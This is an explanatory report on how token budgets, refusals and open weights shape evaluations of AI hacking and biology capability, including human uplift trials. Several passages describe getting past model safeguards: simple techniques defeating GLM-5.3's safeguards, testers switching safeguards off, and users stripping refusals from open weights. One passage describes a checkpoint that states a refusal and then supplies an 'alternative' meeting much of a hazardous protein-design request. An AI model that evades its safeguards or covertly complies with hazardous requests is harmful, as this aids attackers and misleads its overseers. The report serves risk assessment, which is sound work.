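These long runs were cheap. AISI paid about $10 for an average run at the 50-million limit and less than $60 for the most expensive. Most of Irregular's medium and hard challenges cost up to $20 per run, although a few approached $100. Testing is expensive mainly because it requires many tasks and several attempts at each.

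*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind AISI's larger follow-up, covers ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs). All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens, though the bar was low, since a model counted as improving if it was gaining at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. The paper's curves count a task as solved from the first correct answer onwards, so they can level off but never fall, even if a model later abandons a correct answer. That is reasonable for hacking, where an agent can tell when it has recovered a flag and can then stop.

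Newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones did. On the CTFs, they solved more tasks, solved them more consistently and wrote fewer tokens per solution. AISI reports that, although they did better on average, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

### Time horizons

AISI also expresses these results as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, that a model completes with a given probability. To estimate it, testers run a model on tasks of many lengths and fit a curve to its success rate. A common form is

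$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h_{50})^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h_{50}$ is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting $P$ to 0.8 gives the 80% time horizon:

$$h_{80}=h_{50}\cdot 4^{-1/\beta}.$$

If $\beta$ is 1 and a model has a 50% horizon of four hours, its 80% horizon is one hour. A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a human, and the model may take much less or much more time.

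In AISI's follow-up, the best models' 80% horizon on narrow hacking tasks was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Another recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. The horizon can rise this much while the overall success rate rises modestly, because the tasks that need the most tokens are generally those that take people longest, so a small budget prevents the successes that would lengthen the horizon. On The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small company network that would take an expert roughly 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

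The budget also affects how fast AI appears to be improving. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI's estimate had been 8 months. The 4.7-month figure assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens. For models from the past year, AISI found the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. A trend 60% steeper than the 4.7-month one would double horizons about every 2.9 months.

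Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI dating the start of this trend to the emergence of reasoning models. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a similar change of pace in a separate study by the firm Lyptus Research, which estimated a doubling every 9.8 months since 2019 but every 5.7 months since 2024. The timing is consistent with reasoning training having made models better hackers, but agent software, base models and training on programming tasks all improved over the same period, and a trend line can't separate their effects.

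Horizons from different studies are hard to compare. Lyptus estimated a horizon of about three hours for the best models of early 2026, but it used a 50% success threshold, a budget of 2 million tokens and different tasks. By the formula above, the 80% horizon of those models would be shorter, perhaps much shorter.

### What a higher success rate would cost

AISI gives a hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Going from 2 million to 50 million takes $\log_2 25$, or about 4.64, doublings. If success rises with the logarithm of the budget, each doubling therefore adds

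$$\frac{30-5}{4.64}\approx 5.4 \text{ percentage points}.$$

Gaining the 20 points needed to reach 50% would take about 3.7 more doublings of the token budget, or about 13 times as many tokens. The costs in the table are scaled from AISI's average of $10 for a 50-million-token run, on the assumption that cost is proportional to the budget. Irregular proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number of successes.

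| Tokens per attempt | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | $0.40 | $8 |
| 50 million | 30% | $10 | $33 |
| About 660 million | 50% | About $130 | About $260 |

Raising the success rate from 30% to 50% makes each attempt cost 13 times as much and each success about 8 times as much. That is expensive for a tester paying for hundreds of runs, but for an attacker who needs one success, $260 is much less than a skilled person would charge for several days' work.

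Whether many short attempts are better value than one long one depends on how the successes are spread across tasks. If every attempt at every task had an independent 5% chance, 25 attempts with 2 million tokens each would succeed at least once 72% of the time, for the same $10 that buys a 30% chance in one long run. If the model instead always solved one task in 20 and never solved the rest, the average would still be 5%, but repeating the attempts would achieve nothing. The tasks that AISI's models solved only above 10 million tokens are closer to the second case, so an attacker has to pay for long runs to solve them.

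The straight line in this example reaches zero at about 1 million tokens and 100% at about 400 billion, but real curves bend before reaching either limit. Once an agent has made a fatal mistake or met a problem it cannot solve, more tokens raise the cost without helping it succeed. AISI and Irregular found that on difficult tasks the cost per success fell as the budget grew, then rose. Two points also can't show whether the line between them is straight, so the figure for 50% is an illustration rather than a forecast.

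Extrapolating from one model's results can also make a task look much harder than it will be for the next model. AISI's hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, has strong defences and, unlike The Last Ones, no route that its designers deliberately left open. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both newer models solved it in every completed run.

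The cost also fell quickly. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6 Astra's 11 completed runs took a median of 42.6 hours and cost a median of $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so these results measure competence only. In Irregular's own tests, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model found and exploited zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. Its successful runs would also have cost substantially less at the same price per token.

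### Thinking tokens and action tokens

AISI's curves mostly show the effect of letting a model keep working for longer, rather than think for longer. The budgets in McFadyen and colleagues' paper count everything a model reads and writes, including commands, their output and its own reasoning. In their main experiment, they kept every model at high reasoning effort, with up to 16,000 tokens of thinking per call, and varied only the total budget. The hacking runs followed a very similar procedure.

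Reading can use up most of such a budget. Suppose that at each step an agent rereads 99,000 tokens of earlier work and writes 1,000 new ones. A budget of 50 million tokens allows 500 steps, in which the agent writes 500,000 tokens, or 1% of the total. Even if all of those tokens were reasoning, the agent would have reasoned far less than a reader might assume from the size of the budget. The rereading also helps explain the low prices, since developers usually charge much less for text their systems have recently processed.

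*When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of agents with budgets of 100 million tokens, counts reread text in the same way. It argues that this does not change the shape of a curve drawn on a logarithmic scale, because the total grows in proportion to the new text, so leaving out the reread text only shifts the curve sideways. If so, both methods give about the same gain per doubling. But they give different token counts for reaching a given score, so anyone comparing budgets from two studies needs to know which method each used.

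CyberGym is better than AISI's curves at isolating the effect of thinking, because Wang and colleagues varied the amount of thinking but kept the maximum number of steps fixed. GPT-5's gain shows that extra thinking can matter a great deal even when the step limit stays the same, but it comes from one model with a low starting point. AISI's curves cover more models and much larger budgets, but they cannot show how much of the gain an agent would have made by acting more and thinking less.

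The oldest of the ten models in the CTF comparison is OpenAI's o3, so the comparison shows how later reasoning models improve on earlier ones, not how reasoning models differ from chat models. To measure what reasoning adds to a long attack, testers would have to run one model at low and high reasoning effort, with several step limits at each level. If thinking and acting reinforce each other, high effort should help more when an agent has 1,000 steps than when it has 100. It could also help less, because an agent with plenty of steps can learn by trial and error what it might otherwise have worked out in advance.

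### Why extra compute barely helped on HealthBench

McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on five benchmarks outside hacking and found very different gains. The table gives the average gain from raising the budget from the largest that testers commonly use to the largest that the team tried. Some budgets grew much more than others, so the last column gives the average gain per doubling of the budget.

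| Benchmark | Task | Increase in tokens | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics, with code | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| TerminalBench | Work at a command line | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions, without tools | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repairs | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
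| HealthBench | Medical conversations, without tools | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The averages are rough, especially for FrontierMath, where the team used only 12 problems and results varied widely between models. HealthBench stood out because scores barely rose with a budget more than 600 times larger, and all six models had levelled off within 16,000 tokens. Reasoning may still help with medical questions, since 16,000 tokens already gave the models room to reason at length.

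AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. A wrong guess then wastes only a few tokens. On HealthBench, a model can reread its advice but can't test whether it would have helped a patient. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only a model's last answer instead of its best, scores fell more on HealthBench than on any other benchmark, because models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

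Feedback only partly explains these results. In half the runs, the team told the model each answer's score. On Humanity's Last Exam, this almost doubled the gain from a larger budget, from 8.3 to 15.5 points. Many of those questions have short answers, so a model told it was wrong can try another. On HealthBench, models that saw a partial score after each answer gained only half a point from a larger budget. The score may not help much when an answer has many parts and the model can't tell which one lost marks. The models may also have lacked the medical knowledge, or the AI judge may have stopped rewarding real improvements. Agents on SWE-Bench Pro gained little even though they could run code, perhaps because the usual budget was already large enough.

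Laboratory work falls between hacking and HealthBench because experiments give feedback, but slowly. A model that writes a protocol without access to a laboratory gets no feedback, so a budget of 50 million tokens would probably help it much less than it helps a hacking agent. But the agents in *SciResearch-Eval*, which received results from simulated experiments, gained a lot from greater effort. Larger budgets could therefore matter more in biology wherever a good simulator or an automated laboratory can give a model quick results.

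## Open-weight models and the effect of refusals on scores

A refused question usually earns no credit, so a model that often refuses can score lower than a less capable model that answers everything. This matters most when comparing closed and open-weight models, because open-weight models often refuse less and their users can remove any remaining refusals.

In OpenAI's tests of GPT-4.5 on long questions about biological threats, the pre-mitigation version scored between 19% and 59% on four of the five stages and 0% on the other. The released version scored 0% on every stage because it refused to answer. Someone who saw only the released version's scores could not tell that the model's ability varied between stages.

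Refusals made no such difference on other tests. Both versions scored 18% on open-ended ProtocolQA, which covers ordinary laboratory work that a model has little reason to refuse. The released version scored slightly higher on WMDP biology, 85% against 83%, so safety training had evidently not removed the model's knowledge of biology.

Refusals can also distort comparisons between chat models and reasoning models. OpenAI tested how safely three released models responded to known techniques for getting around refusals. Against the most effective tenth of the techniques, o1 scored 0.87 out of 1, GPT-4o 0.37 and GPT-4.5 0.34. A tester who relied on such techniques would get fewer answers from o1 and underestimate its lead over the chat models. But o3-mini, also a reasoning model, responded less safely than GPT-4o to another set of adversarial prompts, though OpenAI had developed that set against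 o3-mini.

### Correcting a score for refusals

One remedy is to score a model only on the questions it answers. Suppose a model refuses a share $r$ of the questions and gets a share $a$ of the others right. Its raw score is $(1-r)a$ and its refusal-corrected score is $a$. The score that would measure its competence is

$$s=(1-r)a+rb,$$

where $b$ is the share of the refused questions that it would have got right. Nobody observes $b$. The raw score assumes that it is zero, and the corrected score assumes that it equals $a$. If the refused questions are harder than the rest, the corrected score is too high by $r(a-b)$.

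That error can reverse a ranking. Suppose a test has 60 ordinary questions and 40 hazardous ones. Model A is able to get 80% of the ordinary questions and 30% of the hazardous ones right, but it refuses all the hazardous ones. Model B answers everything and gets 85% and 35% right. B is better at both kinds of question, but it scores 65%, while A's corrected score is 80%.

Hazardous questions may well be harder, because they often concern rare pathogens and because developers filter some of the relevant material out of the training data. But a model may refuse an easy question because of an alarming word, in which case the corrected score would be too low.

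SecureBio's assessment of the GPT-5.5 checkpoint shows when the correction is useful. On World Class Bio, the checkpoint scored 53.2% and refused about 5% of the questions. GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% on the questions it answered but refused about 16%. Its score would be about 48% if refusals counted as errors and about 64% if they counted as correct answers. If we ignore the checkpoint's few refusals, GPT-5.4 would need to get only about a third of its refused questions right to match the checkpoint, which seems likely given its score on the rest. GPT-5.2 Pro refused about as often as GPT-5.4 and scored 63.2% on the questions it answered, so it would roughly tie with the checkpoint even if it got every refused question wrong.

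On SecureBio's test about pathogens of particular concern, the checkpoint refused almost no questions, while GPT-5.4 refused 35% and Anthropic's Opus 4 refused more than 90%. Both scored higher than the checkpoint on the questions they answered. But a model that refuses 90% of a test and gets 65% of the rest right could score anywhere from 6.5% to 96.5% if it answered every question. Opus 4's corrected score on this test is therefore nearly useless as a measure of competence.

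Testers could instead compare two models only on the questions that both answered. This scores them on the same questions, but it leaves out many of the hazardous ones the test is meant to cover.

It isn't always clear what counts as a refusal, either. SecureBio also tested the checkpoint as an agent on protein-design tasks. On a planning task, every run included a refusal statement, but the checkpoint often went on to offer an "alternative" that met many of the marking criteria for the original request. SecureBio's corrected scores exclude all runs with a refusal statement, so they don't count help that a user would have received.

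### gpt-oss and the models of 2025

When OpenAI released the open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tried to measure the model's competence without the effect of refusals. To estimate what a well-funded attacker could get the model to do, OpenAI made internal versions that complied with unsafe requests and had extra training in biology or hacking. It ran them at the highest reasoning effort.

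| Biology test | Answer format | Compared with o3 | Compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Multiple choice | Lower | Above the average of 40% |
| Gryphon tacit knowledge set | Multiple choice | Lower | Above the 80th-percentile expert (63%), below the consensus (80%) |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Written | Lower | Below the median of 42% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Written | Lower | Below the 80th-percentile expert (36.4%) |

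The models beat individual experts on the two multiple-choice tests, but on the two written tests they fell short of the expert scores that OpenAI used for comparison.

In hacking, the specially trained version of gpt-oss-120b scored within three percentage points of o3 on professional capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete any of OpenAI's five simulated network attacks, even with hints. OpenAI concluded that even after this training, gpt-oss-120b did not reach the company's High capability level in either field.

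OpenAI also asked whether releasing the model would give the public more biological capability than it already had. SecureBio found that the specially trained gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an updated version of DeepSeek-R1, but was less reliable and thorough than o3. Before OpenAI finished its tests, other developers released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and OpenAI found both competitive with its specially trained model.

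In that comparison, the gpt-oss versions could browse the web on the long biological threat questions, while R1, Qwen and Kimi could not and had no extra training. The results are therefore a poor guide to which model is best. But they support OpenAI's narrower claim that gpt-oss added little, because the rival models came close despite these disadvantages.

OpenAI varied the reasoning effort only on harmless tests. Between low and high effort, gpt-oss-120b rose from 50% to 93% on the 2025 AIME mathematics contest, but only from 86% to 90% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and from 53% to 58% on HealthBench. HealthBench, unlike MMLU, left plenty of room for improvement. It would have been useful to run the same model at low effort on the four biology tests for comparison. Anyone with the weights can now do part of this using the public questions.

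### Models that run on a single graphics card

Many small open-weight models, like the one in Ma and colleagues' experiment, are distilled, meaning that they learned to reason by imitating a larger model's output. Others get their own reinforcement learning. A user can run either kind privately on hardware one person could own.

In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) ran Alibaba's Qwen models on ten CyberGym tasks, using one graphics card with 96 GB of memory. They tested 12 configurations, with three runs per task and up to two hours per run. The models succeeded in 85% of runs on the six easier tasks and 19% on the four harder ones. Even the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, succeeded in most runs on the easier tasks, but two of these tasks require little skill because almost any file crashes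 the program.

On the harder tasks, newer models did much better than older ones of the same size. With 27 billion parameters, Qwen 3.5 succeeded in 1 of 12 runs and Qwen 3.6 in 4. Qwen 3.8 also succeeded in 4, but it ran out of time in 7, and a compressed version that ran faster succeeded in 8. On a person's own computer, hardware speed limits how much reasoning a model can do in a given time.

The median run on the harder tasks also grew, from about 60,000 output tokens with Qwen 3.5 to 110,000 with Qwen 3.8 and 150,000 with its compressed version. García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that longer thinking makes up for a smaller model. This is plausible, but the newer models had different training and took more than twice as many actions per run, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of longer thinking.

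Nearly every run examined, including those that failed, correctly identified the flaw. The failed runs could not turn that diagnosis into a working file. One submitted 243 different files, all with the same formatting error, while its written reasoning repeated itself word for word. More thinking did not help because the only feedback was that the program had not crashed, which gave no information about the error.

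### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Government testers have measured the gap between open-weight and frontier models mainly in hacking. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 at its maximum reasoning setting. It estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier across five fields, although in DeepSeek's own results it matched models about two months old. On difficult capture-the-flag tasks, V4 Pro scored 32% (an estimate from a subset of the tasks) and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. On science olympiad problems, the scores were 74% and 79%.

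Britain's AI Security Institute found a smaller gap in July. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that on narrow hacking tasks, V4 Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, V4 Pro did worse than a non-frontier closed model released seven months earlier. GLM-5.2, from Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), was the strongest open-weight model at hacking at the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) likewise put its hacking ability level with Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

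Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, in August. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that it leads the open-weight models on Epoch AI's hacking index. The 6-7 month gap in hacking is larger than the average gap Epoch AI had earlier found in general ability.

| When measured | Tester | Open-weight model | Field | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
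| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best models since January 2026 | General ability | 4 on average |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| After August 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The last row doesn't prove that the gap has widened again, because the tests and methods differ. Some estimates also rest on few tasks. CAISI based its preliminary figure for Kimi K3's hacking ability on a single benchmark with 41 tasks, and warned that this figure was less certain than the others.

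Refusals probably affect these estimates less than they affect biology scores. CAISI tested the closed models with their external safeguards switched off but their refusal training still in place. AISI reports that safeguards barely interfered with its tests of open-weight models.

According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes all of its gains to more reinforcement learning and new training environments. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than twice its predecessor's, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). A larger or better base model can't explain that improvement. But reinforcement learning can also teach a model to use tools and debug code, so the comparison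 doesn't show how much of the gain came from better reasoning.

Even with the improvement, GLM-5.3 did not carry out attacks reliably. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that in Irregular's tests the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

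None of these evaluations estimates the gap in months for biology, but it may be smaller than in hacking. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), an independent evaluation that DeepSeek paid for, found that an August version of V4 Pro beat human baselines on some biology tests and might help with laboratory troubleshooting. The model had substantial knowledge of chemistry but trailed the best models tested, both in difficult reasoning and in knowledge of hazardous compounds.

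Kimi K3 scored 59.3% on SecureBio's molecular biology test, slightly above the GPT-5.5 checkpoint. Opus 4 did better than the checkpoint on the questions it answered, but it refused more than half the test, so its raw score must be below 50%. A ranking by raw scores would put Kimi K3 well ahead of Opus 4, regardless of which model knows more molecular biology.

### What users of open weights control

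A company that hosts a closed model can limit how long it works, watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. As AISI points out, a developer permanently loses these options once it releases the weights. Users can set the reasoning effort and token budget as high as their hardware allows, and they can improve the agent software around the model years later. A score from the week of release may therefore understate what the model will eventually be able to do, and the developer can't recall the weights if a later test shows that the model is more dangerous.

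Long runs can also be very cheap. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Someone could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, though this would achieve little if the model got stuck at the same step each time. Running the largest models privately is harder. GLM-5.2 has about 700 billion parameters, which at one byte each would fill more than seven of the graphics cards that García-Carrasco and colleagues used.

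### Whether compliance by an able model is evidence of danger

Open-weight models often comply with malicious requests, which gives malicious users access to the models' competence. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests in CAISI's tests, but it never refused when CAISI asked it to develop exploits as an agent. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests and never got past Claude's. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM's developer, but CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2 also suggest weak safeguards.

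Concordia AI found that external safeguards made V4 Pro much more resistant to such techniques, especially in biology, but people who download the model can run it without them. For this reason, Concordia AI argues that a model with weaker dangerous abilities can still pose a greater risk in practice. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, joshuasaxe181906 makes the related argument that no single task holds most criminal groups back, but an agent they can run privately could help them with many tasks at once.

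Compliance is weaker evidence of risk when nobody has checked the answers. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than US models, but the test did not measure accuracy. A detailed wrong answer could waste months of a would-be attacker's time. Even a correct answer adds little if the person could have got it from a textbook or an older open-weight model.

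OpenAI relied partly on this last point when it released gpt-oss. The argument is sound for a single release, but every developer can use it in turn. If each new model is only slightly better than the last, open models can become much more capable without any one release seeming to matter.

The same models help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, replies that a hospital can't change its tactics within a week the way a ransomware group can.

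In biology the disagreement is partly about hands-on skill. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His case shows that a determined person can sometimes acquire difficult practical skills, but making an explosive differs from growing and handling a virus, and we can't tell from one success how many others failed.

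When a capable model complies with a hazardous request, that is stronger evidence of danger in hacking than in biology. A hacking agent that produces a working exploit in a test has done much of what an attacker needs, though real networks have defenders that many test networks lack. A correct answer to a virology question is advice that someone still has to carry out in a lab.

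## Trials of people working with and without AI

A test score measures what a model can do by itself. It may be a poor guide to what a person can achieve with the model, because that person still has to ask useful questions, recognise a good answer and act on it. To measure uplift directly, researchers compare the results of a group given AI and the internet with those of a group given the internet alone.

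Two trials used models from around mid-2025, and their results seem to conflict. In one, novices with AI completed a sequence of laboratory tasks no more often than novices without it. In the other, novices with AI did several times better on computer-based biology problems than novices without it.

### The Active Site laboratory trial

Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the laboratory trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. Righetti, who had criticised the tests behind OpenAI's rating of o1-preview, helped design the trial.

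Participants received goals but no protocols, and their only laboratory training was in safety. They had to choose the supplies they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could attempt each task as often as they liked. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before being randomly assigned to a group. The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, with the companies' external safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

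Together, the five tasks modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, though none involved a dangerous pathogen. Cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production were the core series, and the trial mainly measured how many people completed all three.

| Task | Internet alone | Internet and AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
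| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| Core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Only nine people completed the core sequence, five with the internet alone and four with AI. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, with a P-value of 0.059 on a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from AI. A two-sided test would roughly double that value.

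Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the cell culture result was significant (79.7% against 62.5%, P = 0.025). This is weaker evidence than it looks because the team tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, and leaving out people who dropped out can undo some of the balance that random assignment creates.

### What the trial can rule out

When planning the trial, the team assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. In a separate survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Much of the shortfall came from cloning. The team had expected 58.5% of people to succeed at it without AI and 85.5% with AI, but fewer than one in five did in either group.

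With so few successes, the trial had little statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues express the size of an effect as an odds ratio. If a fraction $p_0$ of people succeed without AI and $p_1$ with it, the odds ratio is

$$\frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}.$$

The trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised the rate to about 17%.

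The trial rules out the gain of 15 percentage points that forecasters had expected from AI. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from 9.9 points in the internet group's favour to 6.9 points in the AI group's favour. But the trial doesn't rule out the relative gain they expected. They predicted that the AI group's completion rate would be 2.25 times the internet group's, and the true ratio could be as high as 2.6. The forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would finish, but they may have been right about how much AI multiplies a novice's chances, which matters for risk if many people try.

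Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language account of the trial, concludes that AI probably had no large effect on the core sequence but may have helped modestly with individual tasks. A pooled analysis of all five tasks supports this, with success at a typical task of this kind estimated to be 1.42 times as likely with AI (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is more useful as an estimate than as a test of whether AI helps.

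People with AI also got further through the tasks. The team divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because people had to complete the earlier steps of a task to reach the later ones, so a group that started ahead would tend to stay ahead. Under a statistical model that allows for this, the probability that AI helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. In cell culture, the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average.

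AI seems to have helped people get started and keep going. With more than eight weeks, that advantage might have helped novices finish more work. But the trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, including obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate tasks.

### Why heavier use did not predict success

Hong and colleagues could test whether people who used AI more were more likely to succeed only for cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. Heavier users had somewhat higher odds of success, with an odds ratio of 1.39, but the interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73. The team takes this as evidence against a simple link between the amount of use and success.

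The evidence is weak in both directions because the interval includes a doubling of the odds and the amount of use was not random. People whose cells keep dying have more reason to ask for help, so use could show no link with success even if the AI helped.

AI users sent an average of 23 prompts a day. Forty percent of them never uploaded an image, even though judging the health of cells is partly visual. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users came to think the models were helping them less, while the internet group increasingly thought AI would have helped.

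Participants could get step-by-step instructions for cell culture from the models fairly easily. For cloning, the models had to analyse DNA sequences and recommend specific materials, and they often got both wrong. The AI group submitted its first requests for cloning materials sooner than the internet group but asked for the correct materials at about the same rate. Models had already done poorly with DNA sequences in LAB-Bench, so part of this failure was due to the models rather than the participants' lab skills or prompting.

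The heaviest user's total was 1.4 million tokens over the eight weeks. AISI's hacking agents could use 50 million in a single attempt, although that figure includes text the agents reread. The trial therefore shows what novices gained from ordinary conversations with models, but it provides little evidence about what a model could contribute if someone let it work on a problem for hours.

### The trial on computer-based biology tasks

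The other trial comes from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests models. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave problems from eight test sets to 57 biology novices, who had up to 13 hours for the longest. The AI group could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and compare their answers.

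Novices' accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and just over 17% with AI, or about three and a half times as high. The paper's headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio. The gain is large, but novices with AI still gave wrong answers most of the time.

| Test | Novices, internet alone | Novices with AI | Model alone | Experts |
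|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | – | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 41.1% on average | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | 49.2% | 32.5% |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2% | 60.5% | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8% | 21.1% at best | – |
| Long-form virology task | 58.2% | 53.4% | – | – |

(A dash means that the paper's text gives no figure.)

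Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The comparison favors the novices, who had up to 90 minutes per question on the virology, pathogen and molecular biology tests, while the experts had 15 to 30. It is still remarkable that people with degrees in subjects such as English and film scored that well on virology.

The design combined two experiments. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between AI and the internet alone from one task to the next. This controls for differences between people, but the same ten people produced all the results on six of the eight test sets. Another 47 people with scientific or technical training did the coding and long-form tasks, usually one task each, under a single condition. Only about 15 people attempted each of these tasks across both conditions, so one or two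 unusually able people could noticeably change a group's average.

Some participants found questions from Humanity's Last Exam posted in full online, so the novices' lead over the models on that test deserves little weight. AI made no detectable difference on the long-form virology task. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave everyone the key scientific paper, so no one had to search for it. If so, AI may have helped on other tasks partly by finding information quickly rather than by reasoning about it.

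The paper also reports that 89.6% of AI users gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. Language models produced these figures by labelling what participants had written. The labels look unreliable because they record refusals by AI for 22% of participants in the control condition, who worked without AI. It is plausible that most novices got the help they wanted, but the exact percentage is not very reliable.

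### Why models alone often beat the people using them

On the molecular biology test, a model working alone scored nearly twice as high as novices with AI. A little algebra shows how that can happen. Suppose a model would answer a share $m$ of the questions correctly by itself. Its user also ends up with the right answer on a share $k$ of those questions and on a share $g$ of the rest. The user's score is then

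$$u = mk + (1-m)g.$$

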